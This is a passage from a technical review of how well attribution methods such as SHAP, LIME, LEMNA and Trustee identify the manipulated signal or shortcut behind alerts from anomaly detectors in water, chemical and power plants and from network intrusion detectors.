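The Bari researchers overwrote known columns in Oslo's bus data, but they did not report whether the explanations ranked those columns highest. Researchers studying industrial plants have run this check. They falsify the reading of a chosen sensor, or the state of a chosen valve, and record how the rest of the plant responds. Because they know which signal they changed, they can count how often an explanation ranks it first.

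*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) compares five detectors and eight attribution methods in this way. An industrial control system (ICS) has sensors that measure a process, actuators such as valves and pumps that change it, and controllers that set the actuators based on the sensor readings.

### Two water plants and a simulated chemical plant

Most of the real attacks took place in SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), it can treat five gallons of water a minute in six stages, including a raw-water tank, a fine filter membrane and ultraviolet lamps that remove chlorine. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) lists 51 signals recorded once a second, 24 of them continuous sensor readings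 and 27 actuator states stored as whole numbers. The plant ran normally for seven days and under attack for four. WADI, the second dataset, comes from a similar test plant for water distribution.

Fung and colleagues used 32 attacks on SWaT and 15 on WADI. (Other works list 36 or 41 attacks on SWaT.) Some attacks changed several signals at once, so the 47 attacks contain 67 manipulations. The researchers added 89 manipulations of a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, for a total of 156. They also published a set of 286 simulated manipulations, some of which are harder to detect.

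### From prediction errors to rankings

Three of the detectors are neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM). Each takes the last 50 readings of every signal and predicts the next ones. The reconstruction error of a signal is the squared difference between its measured and predicted values. The network raises an alert when the average error over all signals exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the average error would exceed it for only 0.05% of normal readings, which is still about 43 a day at one reading a second.

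The simplest explanation is raw-error ranking, which sorts the signals by reconstruction error. It uses the same calculation as the Oslo detector, but with a prediction instead of the prototype.

The other two detectors, AR and PASAD, are statistical and treat each signal separately. AR predicts a signal from its last ten values, and PASAD measures how far a signal has departed from its usual pattern.

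Raw-error ranking lists the signals that the model predicted badly, which may not be the inputs that led to the bad predictions. If a false level reading makes the network predict the wrong flow, the flow signal has a large error even though the flow meter is correct. An attribution method lists the inputs that led to the bad prediction, so it can in principle trace that error back to the level reading.

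The researchers had to adapt these methods because the networks make many predictions from 50 seconds of input. For SWaT, they make 51 predictions from 2,550 input values. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA (a relative of LIME designed for security software) explain only one output at a time, so the researchers applied them to the prediction with the largest error. If that prediction belongs to a healthy signal, the method can find the manipulated signal only through its influence on that prediction.

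A saliency map does not require this choice. It uses the network's internals to calculate how much the average error would change if each input value changed slightly, then multiplies each result by the input value. Three more methods refine the saliency map. The eighth, a counterfactual method, replaces a signal's readings with its normal average and records the change in the average error.

Fung and colleagues scored each ranking by dividing the position of the manipulated signal by the number of signals, then averaged the scores over all manipulations. They call the average AvgRank, and lower is better. With 51 signals, 0.2 corresponds to about tenth place, and a random order would score about 0.5. Ranking a neighbouring device highly does not improve the score, although a technician sent to the wrong valve might well notice the right one beside it.

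The methods work well when only one signal changes. In one test, the researchers gave the network an artificial input that it predicted perfectly and then changed a single signal by two standard deviations. On SWaT with the CNN, the saliency map and SHAP ranked the changed signal between second and third on average, and LEMNA ranked it about fourth. Raw error ranked it sixteenth, but this order was reversed on the real attacks.

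### How often the top signal was right

This table gives the results of raw-error ranking at the moment of the alert, over all the manipulations that each detector caught.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
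| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

Even with the best detector, the top-ranked signal was the wrong one in six out of ten cases. An operator who checked ten devices would still have missed the manipulated one about 30% of the time. The statistical detectors caught the most manipulations, but their rankings were much worse.

At the moment of the alert, the more elaborate methods all had a worse AvgRank than raw error on the same network. Depending on the network, AvgRank was 0.19 to 0.22 for SHAP, 0.22 to 0.26 for the saliency map and 0.24 to 0.25 for LEMNA.

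Earlier reports were more encouraging. Kravchik and Shabtai examined ten SWaT attacks and found that the signals with the highest errors pointed to the right place in eight, though the number of signals needed ranged from one to four. Hwang and Lee examined two attacks in another dataset, and the three highest errors were enough to find the manipulated signal in both. These samples are too small to really contradict the later results. Even if the ten attacks had been a random sample, eight successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and two successes out of two show very little.

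### How one valve disturbs the rest of the plant

An attacker might force open the valve that fills the first tank. "Open" is a normal state for that valve, so its reading does not stand out. But the flow meter behind it shows water flowing when there should be none, and the tank level keeps rising. A controller may respond by starting a pump, which changes the flow and pressure in the next stage. The valve is the root cause, but the readings for the flow, the level and the pump are all further from the network's expected values.

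A false sensor reading affects other parts of the plant through the controller. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) describes a case where an attacker falsifies a tank level and the control logic then lets the tank overflow. If the false value is constant and within the normal range, the manipulated sensor may have one of the smallest errors in the plant.

Something similar happened in the tenth SWaT attack. The experimenters raised the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, to 16, which shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The error for AIT504 was too small to trigger an alert. The GRU network issued an alert more than 100 seconds later, after the plant's reaction had increased the errors for other signals.

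A ranking of those errors accurately reflects the anomaly score, but it lists mostly signals that had responded correctly to a false reading. Such correct responses also explain the poor rankings from AR and PASAD. These detectors treat each signal separately, so they cannot learn that a pump normally starts when the level is high, and they count the pump's response as another anomaly.

### When the alert comes too early or too late

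The networks' input window covers 50 seconds. If an alert comes five seconds into an attack, 45 of those seconds are still normal, and an attribution method has little false data to work with. If it comes after two minutes, the whole window falls within the attack, but it also contains the plant's reactions. Few alerts came in between. Of the 103 manipulations the CNN detected, it caught 52 within 50 seconds, 10 in the next 50 and 41 later.

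The next table gives the CNN's AvgRank for each group. For the last column, the researchers chose the window that began when the attack did, regardless of when the alert came.

| Method | At the alert, all | Alert within 50 s | Alert at 50–99 s | Alert after 100 s | Window starts with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.187 | 0.253 | 0.228 | 0.095 | 0.164 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.304 | 0.145 | 0.225 | 0.164 |
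| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.279 | 0.113 | 0.182 | 0.167 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.388 | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.112 |

The fastest alerts had the worst explanations. On a plant with 51 signals, LEMNA would rank the manipulated signal about twentieth after an immediate alert and fifth after a late one. Some immediate alerts may also have been largely unrelated to the attack, because the researchers counted any threshold crossing during an attack as a detection.

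Fung and colleagues conclude that attributions are inaccurate for both immediate and late alerts. The table supports this for SHAP and the saliency map, but raw error and LEMNA did best on the attacks the CNN detected last. The columns cover different attacks, and the middle one has only ten, so part of the difference may come from which attacks are easy to detect quickly. When the researchers followed the same attacks over 150 seconds, raw-error ranking became less accurate, while LEMNA and the saliency map improved.

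Every attribution method did better when the window started with the attack. LEMNA improved most, to between 0.08 and 0.11 depending on the network, or about fourth to sixth place among 51 signals. But control-room operators don't know when the attack started when they receive an alert.

### On/off devices and cautious attackers

Even with that ideal window, valves and pumps that are either on or off were hard to identify. LEMNA's AvgRank was about 0.08 for manipulated sensors and 0.03 for actuators with a continuous setting, but 0.25 to 0.29 for these on/off actuators. Raw error did even worse on them, at 0.33 to 0.36.

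Fung and colleagues suggest that the methods fail because they treat an on/off state as a continuous number. A saliency map calculates the effect of opening a closed valve by a tiny amount, although the valve can only be open or closed. LIME and similar methods may test the network on a valve that is 30% open, a state absent from the training data. Another likely reason is the range of possible values, since a false sensor reading can be far outside anything the plant has produced, while a false "open" is wrong only because of what the other devices are doing at that moment. The good result for continuous actuators does not help at SWaT, where all 27 actuators have whole-number states.

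Small manipulations were also harder to trace than large ones with every method, and attackers can exploit this. In the chemical simulator, the researchers compared a sudden false value with one that drifted slowly to the same level. In the only five cases that all three networks detected, the LSTM network took 1,090 seconds on average to detect the drift, compared with 174 for the sudden change. LEMNA's AvgRank rose from 0.07 for the sudden change to 0.63 for the drift, which is worse than a random order.

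### Combining the methods

Because the methods fail in different situations, Fung and colleagues combined three of them: raw error, the saliency map and LEMNA. For a sensor, the ensemble adds the three scaled scores. For an actuator, it first multiplies the saliency and LEMNA scores by 2.5, because raw error is weak for actuators. According to their conference slides, raw error performs worst late in an attack, while the other two perform worst early because they need some history.

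The ensemble had a better average rank than any single method at most moments and did best 25 to 50 seconds after the alert. With the LSTM network on SWaT, raw-error ranking left the manipulated signal out of the top ten in roughly 40% of attacks, and the best ensemble did so in roughly 20%. They left it out of the top two in about 70% and 40% of attacks, respectively. The researchers chose the factor of 2.5 using the same attacks they tested the ensemble on, so another plant might benefit less.

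The average also hides differences between attacks. In a sample run on the first SWaT attack, raw error ranked the manipulated signal third at the time of the alert, LEMNA ranked it ninth, and SHAP and the saliency map ranked it fifteenth. Over the following period, the saliency map ranked it highest, at an average position of 1.3, compared with 2.8 for the ensemble. An operator who saw these rankings side by side would not know which to follow.

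### What plant specialists said they would accept

The researchers also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems whether imperfect rankings would be useful. They showed the participants a sample output for a SWaT attack and varied the length of the list and how often it would leave out the manipulated signal. The participants rated each version from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful).

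| Signals shown, of 34 | Often missing | Sometimes missing | Rarely missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

Each percentage is the share of attacks in which the manipulated signal would be missing from the list. A list of all 34 signals, which would always include it, received 2.43. The "often missing" column roughly corresponds to raw-error ranking on SWaT, and the "sometimes missing" column to the best ensemble.

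Fung and colleagues conclude that operators would probably find their best method moderately useful. In that column, only the list of 20 signals, more than half of the 34, was rated above 3. The participants were mostly security engineers, consultants and managers. One supervised operators of unmanned vehicles. They rated error rates on paper and never had to locate a fault using a wrong list.

Their comments are more informative than the averages. Some complained that false alarms already sent them on "wild goose chases", and two said people would be unlikely to trust a system with a high error rate. Others said they would use the ranking to choose which tests to run or which written procedure to consult. A list of ten signals can still save work for these purposes, even if the right one is near the bottom.

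The paper also recommends using attributions outside real-time work. After an incident, an engineer can look through the trends in the plant's archive of past readings, called a data historian, estimate when the trouble began and run the attribution on the window that starts there. The method worked even on manipulations that the network had failed to detect. With the CNN, LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.106 for these and 0.112 for the detected ones, whereas raw error went from 0.164 to 0.334. However, an engineer would need another reason to examine a period without an alert. The researchers also took the starting times from the attack records and did not test how well an engineer's estimate would work.

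### Newer methods

Several groups have since tried to account for the connections between devices. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, fit a factorisation machine around the alert, much as LIME fits a linear formula:

score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

The first sum covers single signals and the second covers pairs. The 51 signals form 1,275 pairs, too many to fit separately, so each signal gets a list of ten numbers, v. A pair's weight is found by multiplying its two lists entry by entry and adding the results. An operator can then see when two signals matter in combination. Shapley values hide this because they divide the joint effect between the two signals. In one attack on the sensors AIT402 and AIT502, the pair stood out clearly.

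The new method ranked signals better than SHAP only for some attacks. When several signals were under attack, its AvgRank on SWaT was 0.154, compared with 0.189 for SHAP (lower is better), and it ranked a manipulated signal first 25% of the time, compared with 10% for SHAP. This comparison covers eight detected attacks. Over all SWaT attacks, SHAP did better, with an AvgRank of 0.291 against 0.338 for the better version of the new method, and neither ranked a manipulated signal first more than 7% of the time.

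Every method in this test did better on multi-signal attacks than on SWaT attacks overall, whereas Fung and colleagues had found multi-signal attacks harder. Most of their single-signal cases came from the chemical simulator, which may explain the difference.

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) use a more promising baseline in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. To test whether a flow meter explains an alert, they search the archive for the three normal periods in which the other signals were most similar to their current values. They replace the current flow with the flow from those periods and measure how far the anomaly score drops. This avoids the impossible combinations of readings that an average baseline can create.

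On SWaT, the top three signals included 54% of the manipulated ones on average, and the top ten included 69%. The best earlier method, a version of SHAP for time series, reached 39% and 60%. The general-purpose KernelSHAP reached 5.5% and 14%, no better than picking from the 51 signals at random (about 6% and 20%).

Even the new method left almost a third of the manipulated signals out of the top ten. It may also work less well for late alerts, because once an attack has disturbed most of the plant, few normal periods resemble the current one.

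Other researchers build the plant's layout into the detector. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, from the research group KASTEL, describes a joint project with Carnegie Mellon University on a neural network that learns only along connections that physically exist. The network detects attacks about as well as others do and makes attribution possible, but the description gives no figures on whether the attributions are correct. *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses violations of mass and energy balance as inputs and reports an F1-score of 0.979 for detection, not attribution, on a water-network benchmark.

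Many of these networks use attention, which gives each connection between devices a weight that changes over time. A map of the strongest weights resembles an explanation. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) presents such maps for SWaT. They plausibly showed how a disturbance spread but did not reliably identify its physical cause. Earlier critics, whose argument the paper summarises, had warned of this problem. The weights reflect which signals help to predict one another, and the water levels in two tanks may rise together even if no pipe connects them.

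### Power-plant operators and a donut chart

The water experiments checked the explanations without control-room operators. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues involved operators but did not check the explanations. They built a dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit of the coal-fired power station at Boxberg in Germany, where four or five operators are on duty in the control room. An autoencoder trained on normal operation supplies the anomaly scores. The dashboard used data from a ten-year archive and was not connected to the running plant.

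When an operator selects an anomaly, the dashboard offers several explanations:

- A donut chart shows how much each signal contributed.
- A graph compares the signal's actual course with the course the autoencoder would have expected.
- A timeline marks similar anomalies from the past.
- A list shows the conventional alarms from the same period.

The researchers added a short text summary after the interviews, at an operator's suggestion.

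In September 2023 the researchers presented the dashboard to operators during a training day at a simulator, then interviewed five of them individually for about 15 minutes each. The five ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people with 40 years at the plant, and included control-room operators and field operators, who go out to inspect and repair equipment. They rated each element of the dashboard from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful).

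All five gave the donut chart the highest rating, because they could see from it where to send the field operator. Most also gave the top rating to the comparison of actual and expected trends, which shows the direction and size of a deviation. The Oslo rankings leave out this information, and the existing screens do not display the comparison directly. Operators valued the list of alarms because it saved them from searching for the related alarms when they had to act quickly. This surprised the researchers, who had doubted that repeating information from other screens would be useful.

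The donut chart ranks signals by their raw reconstruction error, added up over the period of the anomaly. This is essentially the calculation that put the manipulated signal first in at most 39% of cases in the study by Fung and colleagues. That figure may not apply to Boxberg, where typical anomalies come from changes in coal quality or a clogged mill rather than from an attacker. But the interviews measured only how helpful the operators expected the chart to be. Nobody gave them an anomaly to diagnose with and without the chart, or showed them a chart that pointed to the wrong signal. The people who built the dashboard also conducted the interviews, which tends to raise ratings.

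The interviews are better evidence about what operators need alongside a ranking. The chart labelled signals with standard equipment codes, which experienced control-room staff can read but a new field operator may not be able to, so the researchers added a tool that decodes them. Some faults never appear in the signals, such as the strange engine noises one field operator mentioned, which a person can hear only by standing next to the engine. All five interviewees agreed that the AI should alert them but never intervene by itself.

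The operators had more doubts about the buttons for confirming or rejecting an anomaly, whose responses the researchers wanted to use for retraining. They said some colleagues might reject everything, and the system would then stop showing real faults. They preferred written notes, which resemble the shift books they already keep, although different people might leave conflicting notes.

The field operators also log their repairs. Comparing this log with the donut charts for the same periods would show how often the top signal pointed to the faulty equipment, but Dix and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

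## Network intrusion detection: when an explanation exposes or hides a faulty model

At the water plants, researchers knew which signal an attacker had changed and could check whether the explanation pointed to it. Explanations can also be used to check the detector itself. A network intrusion detection system labels traffic between computers as benign or as an attack. Machine-learning versions often score above 99% on test data, but they can do so by relying on a shortcut that will not exist on any other network.

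*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that explanations can expose a faulty model. The researchers built Trustee, which approximates a trained model with a small decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about the inputs. They applied it to seven published machine-learning systems for computer networks and found or suspected a defect in every one.

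### How Trustee extracts a tree

Trustee's tree is a global explanation, meant to describe most of a model's decisions at once. The program needs the training data and a way to query the model, and it works as follows:

1. The model labels the training data. Trustee uses these labels in place of the true ones, because the tree has to copy the model, mistakes included.
2. Trustee draws a random sample of the records (the researchers suggest 30%), trains a tree on part of the sample and tests it on the rest.
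3. Wherever the tree and the model disagree, Trustee adds the record to the data again with the model's label, so later trees see it more often.
4. After about 50 rounds of steps 2 and 3, Trustee keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, which is the F1-score of the tree's labels measured against the model's.
5. It prunes this tree to the k branches that classify the most records. Ten is the suggested starting point.
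6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 about ten times and outputs the tree that agrees most with the others.

Pruning matters because a faithful tree can be too large to read; the full tree for one detector had 899 nodes. The last step guards against an unrepresentative sample. When the researchers ran the extraction 50 times on that detector, a few trees agreed with the rest only about 80% of the time.

### A VPN detector that read the wrong bytes

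One of the seven systems was a neural network that detected whether traffic used a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that hides its contents. It read 784 bytes from each recorded session. Its developers had reported precision (the share of its labels that were correct) and recall (the share of cases it found) of at least 99.9% for both VPN and non-VPN traffic.

Trustee reduced this network to a decision tree with three splits, on bytes 43, 47 and 49. The tree's output matched the network's on every test case. The first split was on byte 49, and if its value was 17 or less, the traffic was almost certainly VPN.

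The researchers found the reason in the recordings. All the ordinary traffic included Ethernet headers, which contain the hardware addresses of the sending and receiving computers. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked this header, so their remaining bytes appeared earlier. In those recordings, byte 49 held the protocol number, which is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP, the two main ways of sending data over the internet. In the ordinary recordings, it held the fourth byte of the sender's hardware address, which can be any number from 0 to 255. That byte happened to be 2 on one computer and 13 on another, and the tree separated most of those cases with a second question.

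The model had therefore learned to tell two file formats apart. It would be useless on a real network, where the monitoring equipment records all traffic in the same format.

Jacobs and colleagues then tested this account by overwriting the three bytes in the VPN recordings with values typical of ordinary traffic. If the network had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified all of them. Its F1-score stayed at 0.955. The network had other shortcuts in the same headers, and the researchers had to overwrite much more to remove them. The score fell to 0.856 when they changed bytes 32 to 63, to 0.734 for bytes 0 to 63, and to 0.398 for bytes 0 to 127, where the network did about as well as a coin toss. (Random bytes in a header are also unlike anything in the training data, which may account for part of the fall.)

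So a tree with perfect fidelity correctly showed that the detector was faulty, but it did not describe how the detector worked. When shortcuts always occur together in the test data, fidelity on that data can't show which one the detector uses.

### A sensible rule and 1,000 missed attacks

In another case, the tree looked reassuring. Heartbleed was a flaw in widely used encryption software. An attacker sent a short message that claimed to be longer, and the server filled the rest of its reply with whatever was in its memory. Several groups had trained detectors on CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset that includes recordings of Heartbleed and other attacks, and reported precision and recall above 99%.

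Jacobs and colleagues reproduced such a detector, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). According to Trustee's tree, it recognised Heartbleed by one feature, the size of the largest packet from the server. A security expert would probably approve, since the attack produces oversized replies.

The researchers then deleted that feature, but the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. This time was very long in the recordings because the attacker had never closed the connection between messages. The researchers generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection once the server had leaked its data. The replies were about as large as before, so by the tree's rule the forest should have caught them, but it missed all 1,000.

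Here the tree alone would have hidden the fault. The researchers exposed it by removing features, plotting the remaining features' values, and attacking the detector in a slightly different way.

A third detector, trained on the same dataset, used each of 4,480 header bits as a feature and had an F1-score of 0.999. Its tree began with the "time to live", a counter that starts at a value set by the operating system and drops at every router. In the dataset, all the attacks came from outside the network and most from one operating system, so the detector could identify them by the counter. The researchers deleted this field and other prominent ones until a single header field was left, and the retrained model still scored 0.990. On 12 hours of traffic from a university campus, the original detector recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service attempts, which try to overwhelm a machine with requests.

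These seven systems are not a representative sample, because the researchers could only examine work with published code and data. One shortcut proves that a model is unsound, but a tree that shows no shortcuts doesn't prove that the model is sound. Still, these results are the strongest case for explanations in network security, because the explanations helped reveal faults that ordinary testing had missed.

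The people who benefited were developers, who had the training data, could retrain the model and generate new attacks, and had days to work out what byte 49 meant. An operator responding to an alert has none of these advantages. Jacobs and colleagues note that even for developers, the diagnosis depends on an expert's judgement. They did not study network operators, but they call for studies that do.

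### Two lists for the same 5G alert

Trustee describes a whole detector, whereas Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani studied explanations of single alerts. They compared SHAP with the logic-based method VoTE-XAI on 268 correct alerts from a tree-based detector. VoTE-XAI starts with all the features and checks them one at a time, dropping each one if the remaining features still guarantee the detector's verdict.

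| Dataset | Features | Alerts explained | Features per SHAP explanation | Features per logic-based explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD (floods and port scans) | 92 | 88 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA (attacks on control messages) | 478 | 80 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP (attacks on session management) | 83 | 100 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The SHAP lists include every feature with a positive value, however small, so a cut-off would shorten them. The logic-based lists cannot be shorter without losing the guarantee, but 27 to 41 features are too many to read during an attack. Both methods took a few hundredths of a second or less.

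The two methods sometimes disagreed completely. For one type of port scan, the remaining time to live of the reply packets appeared in 97% of the logic-based explanations, and the total number of bytes in 92%. SHAP gave both features an average score of about zero.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also conclude that the logic-based explanations are more stable, meaning more alike for attacks of the same type. However, they measured stability for SHAP by how much a feature's SHAP value varied, and for VoTE-XAI by how often the feature appeared. A feature whose SHAP value varies between 1 and 8 is unstable by the first measure, even though it would appear on every list. The VoTE-XAI frequencies also come from all the minimal explanations the program could find, often hundreds per alert, whereas an operator would see one.

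Their review of the 37 false alarms in 5G-NIDD is more useful for triage. The explanations for these alarms listed packet sizes and byte counts but lacked the route and connection set-up features that accompanied real attacks. An expert might use this pattern to lower the priority of such alerts. The researchers knew in advance which alerts were false, so someone would have to test whether the pattern helps when the answer is unknown.

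Both methods identified Seq, the sequence number of a flow (the traffic belonging to one connection), as important. SHAP ranked it highly for every attack type in 5G-NIDD, and for all but one type it appeared in every logic-based explanation. Seq is a counter and contains no information about what the traffic did. If the people who made the recordings ran the attacks in blocks, the counter would separate attacks from normal traffic, and the detector's 99.97% accuracy would rest partly on a shortcut. The paper does not test this and treats Seq as a relevant feature. The sender's and receiver's addresses, which SHAP often ranked near the top in the PFCP data, may be a similar shortcut, because laboratory attacks tend to come from a few fixed machines.

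An explanation can therefore be short, stable and provably correct about the model even when the model relies on something that is meaningless outside the laboratory. The list contains a clue to this, but an analyst has to recognise it.

### Real alerts from a university

Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, trained a neural network to sort real alerts from the security operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology. The centre runs Suricata, a program that compares traffic with rules written by people. Over 60 days in early 2022, analysts labelled groups of Suricata alerts as important or irrelevant. The researchers trained the model on a sample with equal numbers of both, and it made 15 errors on 4,000 test cases.

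They then used LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to explain 2,000 of its decisions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline to the actual case. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for the actual case with its activity for a reference input. To measure faithfulness, they replaced random groups of features with baseline values and checked whether the model's output changed most for the groups with the highest attributions. They also asked the centre's analysts to name the five features that matter most, and counted how many of these each method ranked in its top five.

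| Method | Faithfulness (1 is perfect) | Analysts' features in the top five, on average |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 2.6 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 1.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 3.4 |

DeepLIFT did best on both measures and gave the most similar explanations for similar alerts. Kalakoti and colleagues treat overlap with the analysts' list as a sign that the explanations are reliable, which is doubtful because the overlap also depends on the model. If the network had learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation would disagree with the analysts, which is when it would be most useful. An explanation that always named the analysts' top five features would get a perfect overlap score without using the model.

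A related score, the share of total attribution that falls on the analysts' features, averaged 0.78 for DeepLIFT with a standard deviation of 25. This average means little because positive and negative attributions can cancel out, and dividing by a total near zero produces values far outside the range of 0 to 1 expected of a share.

The five features also come from an earlier stage of processing. One is a label from a separate program that groups alerts and marks the unusual ones, and two more are similarity scores from that program. An analyst who sees the label at the top of the list learns that another program also marked the alert as unusual, but still has to find out why. Kalakoti and colleagues did not test whether the explanations changed anyone's decisions.

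### Traffic that cannot exist

Like LIME, SHAP and many other methods, the faithfulness test in Tallinn changes some features and leaves the others alone. This is a weakness because features of network traffic depend on one another.

In an invented example, the packets of a flow range from 60 to 1,500 bytes, with a mean of 400. The detector receives the minimum, maximum, mean and range (1,440). To test the importance of the maximum, an attribution method replaces 1,500 with a typical value of 300. The maximum is now smaller than the mean, and the range no longer matches the minimum and maximum. No traffic could produce this record, so the training data contained nothing like it, and the detector output on which the attribution depends is more or less arbitrary.

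El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, sort the rules that such changes can break into four kinds:

- Values have to be possible in themselves, so a duration cannot be negative.
- Some values have a fixed order, such as the minimum, mean and maximum.
- Some features apply only to one protocol. A UDP flow has no TCP connection flags.
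- Some features follow from others by arithmetic, like the range.

They also prove that if two detectors give identical results for every record that obeys the rules, an explanation method that queries them only with such records must produce the same explanation for both. (For methods that use a model's internals, such as Integrated Gradients, those internals must match as well.) This guarantee no longer holds once the method uses impossible records. In the example, both detectors might score the real flow at 0.9, but one might score the impossible record at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The size of the largest packet would then seem irrelevant in the first detector and decisive in the second, although no real traffic could ever reveal a difference between them.

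To see how much this matters, El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested standard and "protocol-aware" versions of four attribution methods on four public datasets, with three types of detector. Their protocol-aware LIME draws its variants from realistic values for each protocol, then repairs any that still break a rule. They could make this repair with only one of the several algorithms that compute SHAP.

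The largest changes were in LIME. It relies on random variants of each record, so the researchers ran it repeatedly on the same one and measured how much the lists of top features overlapped, with 1 meaning identical lists. In six of the twelve combinations of dataset and detector, standard LIME scored 1, while the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575. Part of LIME's apparent consistency therefore came from the way it generated variants. In the other six combinations, the average rose from 0.31 with standard LIME to 0.58 with the protocol-aware version, about the same level as in the first six. Standard LIME's repeatability thus depended heavily on the dataset.

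Faithfulness scores also changed. The researchers replaced the top features with average values and measured how well the drop in the detector's score correlated with the features' attributions. For LIME, this correlation changed sign in five of the twelve combinations. With neural networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07, so features with higher attributions tended, if anything, to matter slightly less. SHAP's correlation barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62.

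Protocol-aware LIME is not necessarily worse, because a low score may reflect a bad explanation or a bad test. The test replaces features with averages, which again creates impossible records, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to such tests. The same doubt applies to DeepLIFT's 0.76 in Tallinn.

The audit does not fully establish what caused these changes. The new versions both changed how variants were drawn and repaired the impossible ones, and the researchers did not separate the two effects. They also did not count how often the standard methods broke the rules. One of their datasets was CIC-IDS-2017, in which Jacobs and colleagues had found several shortcuts four years earlier. Even a perfect explanation on that dataset might therefore describe quirks of the recordings.

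The audit also shows that feature rankings often disagree. The researchers compared the rankings from 12 combinations of detector, explanation method and version, which makes 66 pairs per dataset. The average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Many pairs involve different detectors, which may rely on different features. But LIME and SHAP disagreed even about the same neural network on the same data, with a correlation of −0.14. The average correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.37 when both methods in a pair were protocol-aware. This is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate, because two of the protocol-aware methods share the same reference record and would tend to agree anyway.

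People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, as several studies cited by El-Mahmoud and colleagues have shown.

### What the proofs establish

Attributions can fail to reflect a model's behaviour even when every record is possible. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the use of attributions to infer how a model's output would respond to a change in its input. Suppose a detector's only input is the packet rate. The baseline is 100 packets a second, with a score of 0.1, and the flagged flow has 900, with a score of 0.9. A complete attribution method must give the packet rate the whole difference, 0.8. It gives the same 0.8 whether the score is still rising at 900 packets a second or peaked at 850 and is now falling, so an engineer cannot tell from the attribution whether a slightly higher rate would raise or lower the score.

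The argument assumes that the model could have either shape, which is true of neural networks. Developers can rule out the second shape by building a detector in which a higher rate never lowers the score, and the attribution then becomes informative about direction. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it does not show how often attributions mislead people about a particular model.

A second line of criticism compares SHAP with logic. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani cite Huang and Marques-Silva, who argue that Shapley values can misrepresent which features matter to a verdict. An invented detector shows how this can happen. It assigns severity 1 to every connection from a blocked address. For other addresses, it assigns 0 if the connection is encrypted and 4 if it isn't. When an encrypted connection comes from a blocked address, the address alone guarantees severity 1, so encryption is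 irrelevant.

To compute Shapley values, we assume all four combinations are equally likely, so the average severity is (1 + 1 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 1.5.

- Learning the address first lowers the expected severity from 1.5 to 1, a change of −0.5. Learning it second raises the severity from 0.5 to 1, a change of +0.5. The average is 0.
- Learning about the encryption first lowers the expected severity from 1.5 to 0.5, a change of −1. Learning about it second changes nothing. The average is −0.5.

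The feature that settles the verdict gets zero, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

A defender of SHAP can reply that the calculation is correct and the critics are asking a different question. The values explain why the severity is 1 rather than the average of 1.5. Someone who wants to know why it is 1 and not some other number should apply SHAP to a different output, which is 1 if the severity is 1 and 0 otherwise. The address then gets 0.5 and encryption gets 0, as logic would suggest. The example also assumes that all combinations are equally likely, which is rarely true of real traffic.

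This is a good defence of the mathematics but a weaker one of the bar chart on an operator's screen, because the operator will read a zero as "this did not matter" unless the display makes clear what the numbers measure.

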